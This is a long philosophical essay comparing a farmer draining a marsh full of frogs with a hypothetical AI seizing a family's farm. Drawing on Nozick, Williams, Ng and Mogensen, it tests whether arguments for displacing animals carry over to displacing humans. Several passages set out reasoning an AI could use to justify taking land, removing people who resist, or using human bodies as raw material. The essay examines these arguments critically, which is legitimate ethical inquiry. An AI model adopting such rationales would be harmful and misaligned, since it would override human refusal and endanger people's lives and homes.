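Nozick's formula, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", ranks people above animals and allows trade-offs only at the expense of animals. Nozick arrived at it by looking for something between persons and stones. He suggested that removing some of a person's features should produce a being that others may not treat as a mere object but need not treat as a person. Animals seem to be such beings. Adding features instead raises the possibility of a being above persons, and Milburn notes that Nozick was open to extraterrestrials being greater than persons.

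An AI could therefore propose its own formula, utilitarianism for people and Kantianism for AIs. If people always gain much more from sacrificing an animal than the animal loses, Nozick's formula allows them to sacrifice animals almost every time, which he thought made animals "too subordinate to persons". Under the AI's formula, the family would be in the same position as the animals whenever the AI gained more from the farm than they lost.

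To reject the new formula, the family would have to explain what gives people their protection. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick doubted that it was intelligence and asked whether beings more intelligent than us would "have the right not to limit themselves with regard to us". He suggested that it was the ability to form an overall conception of one's life and live by it, which he guessed was connected with the meaning of life. The family have this ability even if an AI plans better than they do, and an AI that took their farm would destroy much of what they have planned. But Nozick admitted that he could not yet explain why nobody may destroy a meaningful life.

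Milburn uses animals to raise a difficulty for Nozick's account. If lives gain meaning through attachments to valuable things outside themselves, a cow's affection for her calf might give her life some meaning too. A supporter could answer that only beings who plan their whole lives need the freedom to carry out those plans. Even so, animals might need protection from death and suffering, and perhaps access to the places where they live.

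### Which views protect the family

| View | Does the AI outrank people? | What the view costs |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | No | It must justify one line and rule out any higher one. |
| Unitarian | No | The farmer can no longer appeal to rank. |
| Scalar | Yes | Some people outrank others. |
| Stepped | Yes, if it passes the next step | It must explain where the steps are. |

The single threshold blocks the inference to AI most directly, but its defenders have to be confident that no capacity, even one they cannot imagine, could matter more than the ones people already have. Buchanan's argument shows that better reasoning alone would probably not give a being higher moral status, but it does not rule out that McMahan's new capacities could. The threshold's defenders also need another explanation for the status of the baby and of people who will never be able to give reasons.

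Under unitarianism, the AI has no higher moral status than the farmer, but whether it may take the farm depends on what else one believes. Kagan points out that a unitarian may be a utilitarian or may believe in rights. A utilitarian who accepts that the AI's interests are stronger may have to let it take the farm. If instead every sentient being has a right against harm, the AI may not take the farm for its computing, but that right would also have made it wrong for the farmer to drain the marsh merely because wheat was worth more.

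The family's safest argument is that persons have a right not to lose their homes and lives for someone else's benefit, because of what persons can do, and that they keep this right even if some being outranks them. This argument works with a stepped view, and with a scalar view if the right does not weaken when a higher being appears. It would cover the baby only with some further explanation, such as the baby's potential. The farmer could still say that the frogs lack the abilities on which the right depends, but he would have to explain why a creature that can suffer but cannot plan its life has no right to keep a marsh he merely wants for wheat.

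## Differences between the cases that do not depend on rank

The family can defend their farm without claiming to outrank anyone. They might say that people, unlike frogs, can refuse an offer, that people built the AI, that humans are allowed to be loyal to one another, or that the AI may feel nothing and so gain nothing from the land. To pass the consistency test, a difference must justify both the verdict on the marsh and the verdict on the farm.

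### Making claims and keeping agreements

Unlike the farmer and the frogs, the AI and the family could negotiate. If the AI offered to buy the farm, the family could refuse, ask for more money or suggest a site in the desert. They could also sign a lease and keep to it.

Williams gives this difference a lot of weight in *The Human Prejudice*. Animals are good at many things, he writes, but not at asking for justifications or understanding them. Oppressed groups of people can come to speak for themselves, but animals will always need humans to act as their trustees. He concludes that the only question about animals is how we should treat them. Anyone who asked only that question about intelligent visitors who had their own rules and could argue back would badly underestimate the problem.

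The AI would make a similar mistake if it asked only how to treat the family. By taking the land, it would override a refusal it had heard and understood, something the farmer never did. The AI's greater intelligence does not remove this difference, and may make the refusal harder to ignore, since a very capable AI would easily understand what the family want.

However, animals can want things without being able to claim them. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) discusses evidence that hermit crabs weigh the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon. The crabs may do this without any conscious experience, but if they do feel the shock, their behaviour shows what matters to them. The family's baby cannot refuse an offer either, but its parents can refuse for it, and a trustee could do the same for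 the frogs. The ability to make claims therefore explains why the AI should negotiate with the family, but not why the farmer could ignore the frogs.

One attempt to explain both cases openly relies on the idea that might makes right. On this argument, a sapient species is one that can pass on far more through culture than through genes, so its technology can keep improving. If a society denies such a species moral weight, the species will sooner or later object, possibly with weapons of mass destruction. The society must therefore cooperate with it or fight a war of annihilation. Frogs will never be able to build such weapons, so people are free to decide how much to care about them.

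The AI's incentive to bargain protects the family only while they are dangerous. Suppose the AI expects to gain $100 million from the farm, and the family and their neighbours could do $30 million of damage by cutting its power lines. The AI would do better to buy their consent at any price below $30 million than to take the farm by force. If it then finds a way to limit the damage to $10,000, their consent is worth no more than $10,000 to it. The family can still argue, bargain and keep promises as well as before, but they can no longer do much harm, and an agreement that depended on their ability to do so would probably not last.

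The philosopher David Hume accepted this consequence in 1751. He imagined rational creatures too weak ever to make people feel their resentment, and concluded that people would owe them gentle treatment but not justice. He thought people already stood in this relation to animals. If he was right, an AI that became strong enough would owe the family no justice, however well they could argue.

Alternatively, a refusal could count whether or not anyone can enforce it. Most people believe this about each other. Robbing someone too frail to resist seems worse than robbing someone who can fight back, and a promise to a dying friend should still be kept after the friend dies. This version protects a powerless family, but it relies on something like Buchanan's respect for beings who can exchange reasons, and therefore depends on the threshold view.

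Even then, the two sides might be unable to live together. Williams suggests that humans and aliens could share moral principles and still be too different for a common life. The best they could do might then be a non-aggression pact and coexistence at a distance. The family would probably welcome such a pact, but they would need the AI to keep it even after it had nothing left to fear from them.

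### What makers may ask of the AI

People would have made the AI that displaced them, whereas the frogs a farmer displaces did not make the farmer. An AI that drove people off their land might therefore seem like a son who throws his parents out of the house they raised him in.

The comparison with parents supports the family's case less than it seems to. Children owe their parents gratitude mainly for care, and a couple who had a child only to get a farmhand could not expect much gratitude. Companies that build an AI to sell its work are closer to that couple than to loving parents. The family also had no part in building the AI, so the AI would owe any gratitude to someone else.

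Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that the relationship between people and an AI they create gives duties mainly to the people. If people made an AI with a mind like ours, our having created it would not reduce our duties to it. We would probably owe it more than we owe human strangers, as parents owe more to their own children, because we would be responsible for its existence and for much of how its life went.

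The son may not throw strangers out of their house either, so if taking the family's farm is wrong, it is wrong even if he owes them no gratitude. If some enormous benefit would otherwise justify taking it, a debt of gratitude might entitle the family to a better settlement, but hardly to a veto.

A different argument concerns where a being's wants come from. *Evolution and Ethics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that sapient beings that evolved have a "dramatically different ethical status" from well-designed created ones. Natural selection gave people needs that nobody can simply redesign, whereas engineers might build a machine that wants nothing for itself. In reply to a commenter, the author limited the claim to the ethics of evolved beings who had built their machines in the right way, so that the machines did not want moral standing. The argument is therefore weakest against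 an AI that wants the family's farm for its own purposes, because that AI may well not be such a machine.

In *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery uses an example to distinguish making a successor from having descendants. She can accept very gradual change in which each generation endorses the next, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The chimpanzees helped the llamas rise, but this gives them little reason to welcome the result, because the llamas are not their children. Someone who shares this reaction will not be consoled that humans built the AI.

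Before an AI exists, its makers have a much better claim to avoid being displaced by it. Engineers who decide not to build an AI successor do not wrong it, just as a couple who decide not to have children do not wrong the children they would have had. The animals that people displaced had no such choice about whether humans would exist.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise the possibility that, if beings with more reason, emotional depth and artistic talent than ours would outrank us, we should concentrate on creating them, "after which we can bow out". They do not endorse this conclusion, but they doubt that it is obviously false. It assumes that people must create excellent beings whenever they can, which few would accept as a rule about having children. Even a duty to create such beings would not obviously include a duty to leave the world to them.

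People may therefore decline to create a rival. But once the AI exists and has interests of its own, its makers cannot destroy it merely because they were free not to build it. The family also cannot decline on behalf of the companies that want to build it.

### Loyalty to humans

When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking how intelligent the victims are. Williams uses this example against the philosopher Peter Singer, a leading critic of speciesism. Singer holds that how serious it is to kill a being depends on the individual's characteristics, such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those characteristics should matter if being human does not, since people value both.

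Williams thinks the idea here is loyalty to one's species, or identity with it, which he compares to Basque separatists' loyalty to their people. Humans seldom need to state it because no other species on Earth can appeal to a loyalty of its own. He doesn't offer it as an excuse for treating animals badly. He thinks a humane outlook also includes concern for animals, and that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies.

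Singer and many other utilitarians correct for favouritism by imagining an ideal observer who knows about everyone's experiences and cares about them all equally. Williams objects that nobody who uses this model has taken it seriously, because anyone who took on all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. He concludes that humans can stay sane only if they care more about some beings than others.

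Singer replies, in a passage quoted in Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), that Williams's observer cares only about suffering. Singer's own theory also counts pleasure and satisfaction, and he thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who weighed everything to destroy the world. Grau answers for Williams that a sane and decent person who felt all that suffering would get little consolation from also feeling the pleasure.

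Singer is right that his theory does not recommend destroying the planet. Grau's answer shows how badly a person would cope with the observer's knowledge. That is a reason not to live by the model, but it does not show that the model's verdicts are false. Singer's reply does little to protect the family, however. An observer who only wanted to reduce suffering might eliminate the AI along with everyone else, but one who also counts happiness could prefer a blissful AI to the people on the farm.

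The bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues more directly against the importance of species. He imagines discovering that half of humanity is made of silicon instead of carbon. Most people would probably not mind, which he takes as evidence that species membership does not matter to them. Grau replies that they are using the everyday idea of a human being, which would cover both halves, rather than the biologist's definition. This is a reasonable defence of Williams, but it makes loyalty a less reliable barrier against AI, because if a silicon person can be one of us, an AI that had lived among people for generations might become one of us too.

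Panickssery makes a simpler argument in *Why I am not a successionist*. She admits that it would be hard to justify a theory on which value requires "biological meat-humans", but she objects to AI succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she doesn't think she needs a theory of value to refuse.

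She describes this preference as biologically hardwired. A commenter replied that he also has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Biology can explain a preference without justifying it, so the case for loyalty to humans has to rest on people endorsing it when they think about it. Most people probably would, just as most parents endorse loving their own children more than other people's.

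A preference for one's own family gives nobody else a reason to prefer that family. Panickssery accepts this, and says it would be odd to tell someone else to prefer her family to their own. She hopes instead that people will agree on a right to prefer their own families, and on wanting the species to survive. The AI is not a member of that species, so loyalty gives it no reason to turn back, even though it gives the family a reason to block the road.

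Williams quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Max Stirner on this situation. Stirner says that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down, because he is defending himself and not a right. The family could fight the AI on the same grounds without having to show that it was doing wrong, but they would also have to stop claiming that it was.

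Parents may favour their children, but that loyalty does not entitle them to take the neighbours' house. If loyalty to one's own kind did permit evictions, it would permit an AI to evict people as well as a farmer to evict frogs. Allowing only the farmer's eviction therefore requires some further difference between frogs and people.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander appeals to rights. He finds it very strange to suggest that opposing the English colonists' destruction of Native Americans was racist, whether or not the opponent was Native American. In his view, the victims' basic rights decide the question, whichever side is more advanced. An appeal to rights gives the family a complaint that the AI should recognise, which loyalty alone could not do.

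Relationships can also favour the animals. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, whose book *The Moral Circle* is reviewed by Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, allows people to give some priority to those they have bonds with, those they are best placed to help, and those they have harmed. The last of these gives the farmer a special reason to help any frogs that survive the draining.

Williams ends with a harder case for people who reject loyalty altogether. In his example, wise and benevolent aliens conclude that human prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who want to judge impartially might have to agree, and treat their own reluctance as one more prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?", which many readers, and presumably the aliens, would answer at once.

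### Whether the AI is conscious

The wheat from the drained marsh feeds people who enjoy eating and suffer when they go hungry. If the AI has no experiences, its data centers may benefit nobody once the people are gone, and the better-use argument would fail by its own standard. Alexander thinks it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe. He hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete humans would be conscious, but thinks it's possible that only a few kinds of information processing are conscious.

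This reply assumes that only conscious beings can benefit from anything, which some philosophers dispute. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe the debate over consciousness and moral status as far from settled. Many philosophers think some form of consciousness is enough for moral status, others think moral status requires it, and still others deny both. The answer also depends on what consciousness is. If everything is conscious, as panpsychists believe, and consciousness is enough for moral status, then even stones have moral status. If nothing is conscious in the relevant sense, as some illusionists hold, and moral status requires consciousness, then nobody has moral status.

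Someone who thinks a being can benefit without consciousness might say that the AI benefits whenever it achieves its goals. But a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position, and hardly anyone thinks that winning is good for the program. Someone defending the AI on these grounds would have to explain why more sophisticated goals make a difference without experience. The best answer may be complex agency, since a being that plans and acts on reasons has more in common with a person than a chess program does.

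The family might say that the AI should leave them alone as long as nobody knows whether it is conscious. Whether this argument works depends on how one handles uncertainty. In the invented valley, the town had 30,000 units of welfare a year, and the machinery had 60,000 if its 1,000 minds could feel and none if they could not. If *p* is the probability that they can feel, the machinery's expected welfare is 60,000*p*, which exceeds the town's when *p* is above 50%. With 10,000 such minds, the threshold falls to 5%. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a planet covered in server farms that have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AIs, where people live modestly as maintenance workers. The expected number of blissful minds is a trillion, so a calculation of this kind can favor the AIs even when they are probably not conscious.

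A more cautious rule would give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes. Under such a rule, someone might give up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500, although the expected loss is only 5. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that caution alone does not settle which mistake to avoid. The AI might remove people for the sake of machines that feel nothing, or the family might keep land from minds that would have flourished on it. The first mistake seems worse here, because human extinction is irreversible, whereas people could make room for conscious machines later. That is a good reason to wait for better evidence, but not to refuse regardless of the evidence.

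The same caution applies to the frogs. In another of the books under review, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that people should consider precautions for any being that might realistically feel pleasure or pain. His list includes all adult vertebrates, and so the frogs, voles and herons, as well as AI systems with features that some theories associate with consciousness. In one such theory, global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a system makes it widely available to its different parts.

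Scientific opinion about who can feel has changed a great deal. In the 1970s, American doctors often operated on babies without anaesthesia because they doubted that babies felt pain. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that many serious AI researchers now think conscious machines are coming soon. If good evidence showed that the AI could feel, the family could no longer use this reply. Evidence that one machine felt nothing would not help them against a later machine that could feel.

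## Whether displacement is bad for wild animals

If frogs can feel, it matters what their lives are like. A few writers think most wild animals suffer so much that the world would be better with fewer of them. If these writers are right, the farmer may have done some good by draining the marsh, apart from growing wheat there.

### Three harms of displacement

Draining the marsh can do harm in three ways:

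- Animals that live there, such as the voles and herons, suffer and die.
- Later animals never come to exist. There will be no tadpoles next spring or in any spring after that.
- A species or a community of species disappears.

The voles' suffering is bad whatever their lives were like before. Whether death also harms an animal depends on the life it still had ahead, not on the average life in its species. An adult frog has survived the stage at which most tadpoles die, so it might still have some good years left even if most frogs have bad lives.

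The objection to losing a species doesn't depend on average welfare either. *Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* notes that many conservationists value the survival of species separately from the experiences of individual animals. They would regret the extinction of a frog species even if its members had lived miserable lives. The farmer doesn't cause an extinction when he destroys the community on his land, because the same species of frogs also live elsewhere.

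Whether the average life is good matters only for judging the loss of the generations that are never born. A frog that is never conceived can't be harmed, so the question is whether the world is worse without it. Some people think it is bad to create a miserable life but not bad to leave a happy one uncreated. They would see no loss in the missing frogs, whether their lives would have been good or bad. For anyone who adds up welfare, however, these generations could matter more than all the other effects of displacement, because they will eventually far outnumber the animals that were alive when the farmer dug his ditches.

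### The argument that most wild lives are bad

In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defined an animal's welfare as its enjoyment minus its suffering, and argued that most animals that die before mating have negative welfare. A female bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs at a time. If the number of bullfrogs stays about the same, on average only two of her offspring survive to replace her and her mate. Most of the rest starve or get eaten, and Ng found it hard to imagine that such a life could be good on balance. Since these short lives greatly outnumber the long ones, he concluded that having fewer short lives would increase total welfare.

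Ng illustrated this with an animal that has ten offspring. Three survive and have a lifetime welfare of 2 each, while seven die young with a welfare of −1 each, so the total is 6 − 7 = −1. If the animal had five offspring and two survived, the total would be 4 − 3 = +1. He therefore proposed lowering birthrates rather than reducing habitat. He advised "extreme caution" about disturbing the biosphere, and later said he opposed destroying it because people might eventually learn to help wild animals.

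Brian Tomasik (2016), in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, drew the conclusion that Ng had avoided. He thinks there are far too many small animals for people to look after, so the best option is to have fewer of them. He accepts that burning a rainforest or building over a swamp usually causes severe suffering at the time, but he expects it to prevent more suffering than it causes, because fewer animals will be born over the following decades.

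Tomasik also puts great weight on how animals die. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009), he says he would give up several years of his life to avoid the average death in the wild. Many small mammals and birds live only one to three years as adults, and many insects only weeks, so they have little time for enjoyment that could make up for such a death.

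His argument doesn't support every habitat conversion. He is concerned with how much plant growth there is to feed animals that can feel, and irrigating a desert for cattle may increase it. To defend the farmer with this argument, one would have to know whether the wheat field supports fewer of these animals, possibly including insects, than the reeds did.

### The error in Ng's model

Ng also argued mathematically for what he called the "Buddhist Premise", that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment. Feelings use an animal's energy and tissue, and Ng assumed that natural selection produces them efficiently. In his model, animals that reproduce feel enjoyment and those that fail feel suffering. Selection makes the gap between the two as large as limited resources allow, because the gap motivates the animal. Each extra unit of resources also adds less feeling than the one before. Ng thought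 it followed that suffering must exceed enjoyment whenever more animals fail to reproduce than succeed.

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that suffering does not necessarily dominate. When failure is common, suffering intensely each time would use up a lot of an animal's resources, so selection favours weaker suffering in each failure. Total suffering can therefore be lower even though failures are more common.

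Suppose that the strength of a feeling is *C* raised to the power *a*, where *C* is the resources spent on it and *a* is between 0 and 1. If there are *n* failures for every success, the model makes the enjoyment of one success *n* raised to the power *a*/(1 − *a*) times as strong as the suffering of one failure. With eight failures for every success, and the suffering of one failure counted as 1, the totals are as follows:

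| Value of *a* | Enjoyment of one success | Suffering of eight failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3/4 | 512 | 8 |

Suffering predominates if *a* is below one half, and enjoyment if it is above. Nobody knows which is true, so Groff and Ng concluded that evolutionary theory alone cannot show which predominates. Veit and Browning (2021), in *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, complained that people writing about wild animals were still relying on the original premise.

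But the correction isn't evidence that wild lives are good. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026) gives the example of sea turtles. Most hatchlings die young, but one that survives may live another 50 to 80 years and will need its limbs, so it benefits from feeling pain when something injures them. There is no selection pressure to remove that pain in hatchlings that a bird is about to eat. Hunger is also unlikely to fade just because it is common, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food.

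### The case that wild lives may be good

In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, Browning and Veit (2023) argue that the pessimists describe suffering in detail and hardly count pleasure. A cold animal suffers, but it then enjoys curling up in its den. Animals may also enjoy eating, exploring and playing, and birds may enjoy singing. Death may be less terrible than it looks, because predators often kill quickly and fear can dull pain. Rats, for example, become less sensitive to pain when researchers expose them to a cat.

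Their best reply to Ng is that most animals could have bad lives even if total enjoyment exceeds total suffering, because the survivors live so much longer. In their example, a cod lays two million eggs, a tenth of the eggs hatch, a tenth of the hatchlings can feel, and each of these suffers for ten seconds before it dies. Together they suffer for 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, which at the maximum intensity of 100 comes to about 230 units of suffering. The two survivors live for 16 years each, or 11,680 days in total. If their lives are barely positive, at 0.1 a day, they have about 1,170 units of enjoyment.

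Enjoyment is then about five times as great as suffering. (Browning and Veit say more than eight times, but that doesn't follow from their figures.) But this result depends heavily on how long each hatchling suffers. If it were a minute instead of ten seconds, there would be about 1,390 units of suffering, more than all the survivors' enjoyment. *Most Animals Have Bad Lives* (2025) assumes that young fish that have become conscious take about a day to die, since most probably starve. A day of hunger may be much less intense than being eaten, but it lasts 8,640 times as long as ten seconds.

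Browning and Veit don't claim to have settled the question, and they call for measurements of how animals of different species and ages fare. Until we have those, the frogs' supposed misery is a poor reason to drain a marsh, because the animals living there will certainly suffer and we can only guess that preventing later births would be a benefit. Browning and Veit add that even if wild lives were bad, it would be better, where possible, to improve them than to get rid of the animals.

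### Replacing many lives with fewer, better ones

Suppose instead that most wild lives are slightly good. Then the farmer has prevented many good lives, but he can reply that the people who eat his wheat have much better ones.

The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, considers this reply on the scale of the whole human species. Total utilitarians usually think that human extinction would be terrible because so many happy people would never be born. Mogensen points out that those people might displace far more animals. If the animals' lives were even slightly good, their total welfare could be greater than ours, which would give total utilitarians a reason to favour human extinction.

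Mogensen doesn't claim that the animals' total is greater. He notes that human technology may be the only way to protect life on Earth when the Sun becomes too bright, in roughly a billion years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said he still suspects that human extinction would be very bad. He also expects that an AI that wiped out humanity would probably be bad for wildlife.

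The choice between many animals and fewer people resembles what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which says that for any population of people with excellent lives, a much larger population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better. Parfit illustrated such lives with people whose only pleasures were "muzak and potatoes" and, in later work, with lizards basking in the sun. Mogensen suggests that a typical wild animal's life may be hardly better than that, if it is good at all.

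The invented valley can illustrate the problem. It has the same animals and people as before, but the AI now has only 100 minds, each with 200 units of welfare a year. The last two columns count only the welfare above a certain level in each life and subtract any shortfall.

| Population | Number | Welfare each | Total | Total above 1 each | Total above 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | 400,000 | 0.1 | 40,000 | −360,000 | −1,960,000 |
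| Farming town | 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 27,000 | 15,000 |
| AI | 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 19,900 | 19,500 |

As before, the animals have more total welfare than the town. Most people would probably still prefer the town, because its inhabitants have far richer lives. Anyone who prefers it for that reason accepts that a few rich lives can be better than many poor ones, even when total welfare is lower. The AI can use the same reasoning to prefer its 100 minds to the 3,000 people in the town.

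A theory can rank the town above both only if it favours richer lives up to a point. Critical-level utilitarianism is one candidate. It holds that a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some level, and worse if its welfare is below that level. With these numbers, the town is best at a level of 1 and the AI is best at a level of 5. The town comes first only if the level is between about 0.03 and 3.4.

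This theory also implies that most wild animals make the world worse by existing, even if they enjoy their lives. Some of its defenders avoid this by setting a lower level for animals with little sense of their own past and future. Mogensen objects that this brings back the repugnant conclusion, since a large enough number of barely happy ants would then be better than any population of flourishing people.

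Another theory gives absolute priority to higher goods, such as autonomy, art and scientific understanding, so no amount of basking in the sun could outweigh the lives of people who have these goods. Suppose the AI has only the same higher goods as people, and the welfare of both the people and the AI minds consists of them. The town's total of 30,000 units is then greater than the AI's 20,000, so the family could prefer people to animals without having to make way for these 100 minds. They would still have to make way for the earlier AI with 1,000 minds, whose total was 60,000. And if the AI had a still higher kind of good that people lack, the same priority could put it above any number of people.

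In the interview, Mogensen warned listeners to be suspicious of such theories because it would be "awfully convenient for us" if they were true. He also pointed out that AI systems might have a greater capacity for suffering as well as happiness, so replacing people with them could be much worse than leaving the valley as it was.

### What carries over to humans

If the farmer defends displacing frogs by saying that their lives are miserable, the AI cannot say the same about people whose lives are good. In a survey that Mogensen cites, about 84% of people worldwide said they were very or quite happy. People may exaggerate how happy they are, but even someone whose life is bad can refuse to have it ended. Tomasik's argument also assumes that there are too many small animals for anyone to help. This is much less true of people, and a very capable AI could probably help them more easily than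 they can help each other.

The argument would apply to happy people only if suffering had special priority. Mogensen discusses the view that some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. In a large population, a few people will probably suffer that badly, however happy the others are. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that someone who holds this view may also think that killing is bad in itself. It would then matter a great deal whether people chose to have no more children or an AI drove them off their land.

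If the farmer's defence is that fewer, richer lives are better than many poorer ones, the AI can use the same defence to justify displacing the family. The family would have to argue that the AI's lives are not richer, or find a theory in which greater richness stops justifying displacement above the human level, for some reason other than convenience.

However, comparing possible populations doesn't show that anyone may replace one with another. The table ranks the town and the AI as if the valley were empty and someone were deciding whom to put there. But the family already live there, and they would suffer and die if the AI replaced them. They could admit that the AI's valley would be better and still object. The voles and herons were also there before the farmer came, though, so he needs some other justification for what he did to them.

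## Harm as a side effect and harm as a means

The farmer might defend himself by saying that he never meant to harm the voles and herons. He wanted a dry field, and would have been just as pleased if no animals had lived in the marsh. People often excuse habitat loss this way, because hardly anyone who clears land is trying to hurt the animals on it. They cause side-effect harm, which the agent foresees but wants neither as a goal nor as a means to it. An old doctrine in moral philosophy supports this excuse, but only under conditions that people who make this excuse tend to leave out.

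### The doctrine of double effect

Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. The act has two effects, saving one life and ending another, and the defender intends only to save his own life. Aquinas added that the killing becomes unlawful if the defender uses more violence than he needs. Later Catholic writers developed this into the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version from 1949, which permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

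1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a "proportionately grave reason" for permitting the bad effect.

The usual example is two bomber pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering, while a tactical bomber destroys a military base knowing that civilians nearby will die. Even if both kill the same number of civilians, most people condemn the terror bomber and think the tactical bomber may be justified.

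The farmer resembles the tactical bomber. Digging ditches is not wrong in itself, he intends to grow wheat, and the wheat grows because the water has gone, not because the frogs have died. He meets the first three conditions, but he still needs a serious enough reason. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones may intend only to relieve pain, but nobody would accept that as a defence.

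Many philosophers would add a fifth condition, that the agent must try to keep the harm small. Michael Walzer, who wrote about the ethics of war, argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm.

### Using victims and removing obstacles

It is hard to say what a person intends. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to look dead until the war is over, so the bomber could claim not to intend their deaths. Philippa Foot imagined cave explorers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the entrance. They blow him up with dynamite and say they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) open their discussion of this problem with a Talmudic saying that nobody can cut off a chicken's head and disclaim responsibility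 for its death.

The American philosopher Warren Quinn (1989) tried to avoid the problem in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* by defending a version of the doctrine in which the agent need not intend the harm itself. It is enough that the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and that this harms them. Quinn called this direct agency and held that harm caused this way needs a stronger justification than equal harm caused indirectly. The terror bomber wants his bombs to hit civilians, so his agency is direct whether or not he strictly needs them to die.

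Fischer and his co-authors doubt that Quinn's definition of direct agency works. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date without Sam listening, so he lies to Sam to get him out of the library. Sam is on his way to the coffeehouse when a drunk driver kills him. By Quinn's definition, Jack has caused Sam's death through direct agency, although he is nothing like a terror bomber. This is a good objection, but it matters little for land clearing, where the deaths are predictable.

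According to McMahan's *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018), Quinn also distinguished two kinds of direct agency, one in which the agent "benefits from the presence of the victim" and one in which the agent removes an obstacle that the victim presents. Quinn suggested that exploiting a victim is harder to justify than removing a victim who is in the way. McMahan describes a man who must cross a narrow, wobbly bridge to escape a murderer while a hiker is on it. If he shakes the bridge to tip her off, he removes an obstacle. If he runs across, meaning to jump over her but expecting her to fall, he kills her as a side effect. He doesn't use her in either case, since he would have been better off if she had stayed at home.

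A rough test is to imagine the victims had never been there. If the agent's plan would have gone just as well, the harm is probably a side effect. If it would have gone better, he may be removing an obstacle. If he would have lost something he wanted from them, he is using them.

| Part the victims play | What humans do to animals | What an AI might do to humans |
|---|---|---|
| None | Clear a forest with animals inside | Build over the land they live on |
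| Obstacle | Fence out elephants or kill wolves | Disable people who might interfere |
| Something to use | Hunt for meat, hides or ivory | Take human bodies as raw material |

Two well-known remarks about AI belong in different rows. In October 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions from the public on Reddit (UPI, 2015). He told a teacher that the real risk from AI was competence, not malice. His full answer, in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, compares humanity to the ants in a valley that an engineer floods for a hydroelectric project. The engineer does not hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley, "too bad for the ants". Their deaths are a side effect, because the reservoir would fill just as well if there were no anthill.

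Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that an AI might neither hate nor love people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This AI gains something from its victims, though only a little, since rocks contain plenty of the same elements. It uses them as a hunter uses a deer. Saying that it only wanted the carbon and that the deaths were incidental would not excuse it, because the cave explorers' excuse fails in the same way. On Quinn's account, Yudkowsky's AI would need a stronger justification than Hawking's engineer, although neither bears its victims any ill will.

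The same project can also move from one row to another. As long as the family on the farm only live there, the AI can divert the river without considering them. If they block the road to the building site, they become an obstacle, and the AI may decide to remove them. People are much more likely than frogs to organise resistance, so an AI that began by ignoring them might soon be attacking them. This difference between the farm and the marsh counts against the AI. But it doesn't distinguish the AI from a rancher who shoots wolves, and a strong enough AI could build around the protest.

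The rancher might reply that wolves, unlike frogs, are a threat, because they kill his sheep. McMahan considers people who threaten others through no fault of their own, such as a drugged child soldier whose captors have lied to him. He argues that the child keeps his right not to be killed, so it is normally wrong to kill him to save just one other person. Helen Frowe, whom he is answering, disagrees. Like the child, a wolf is not responsible for the threat it poses. If McMahan is right, the wolf keeps whatever protection it had before it attacked, and the rancher has to argue that it never had much.

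### Why lack of intent does not separate the two cases

The AI that takes the farm diverts the river to run its computing halls. It does not want the family to die, and their deaths don't help it compute. It therefore meets the same conditions about intention that the farmer met when he drained the marsh. If the farmer can excuse the frogs' deaths by saying that nobody wanted them, the AI can excuse the family's deaths in the same way.

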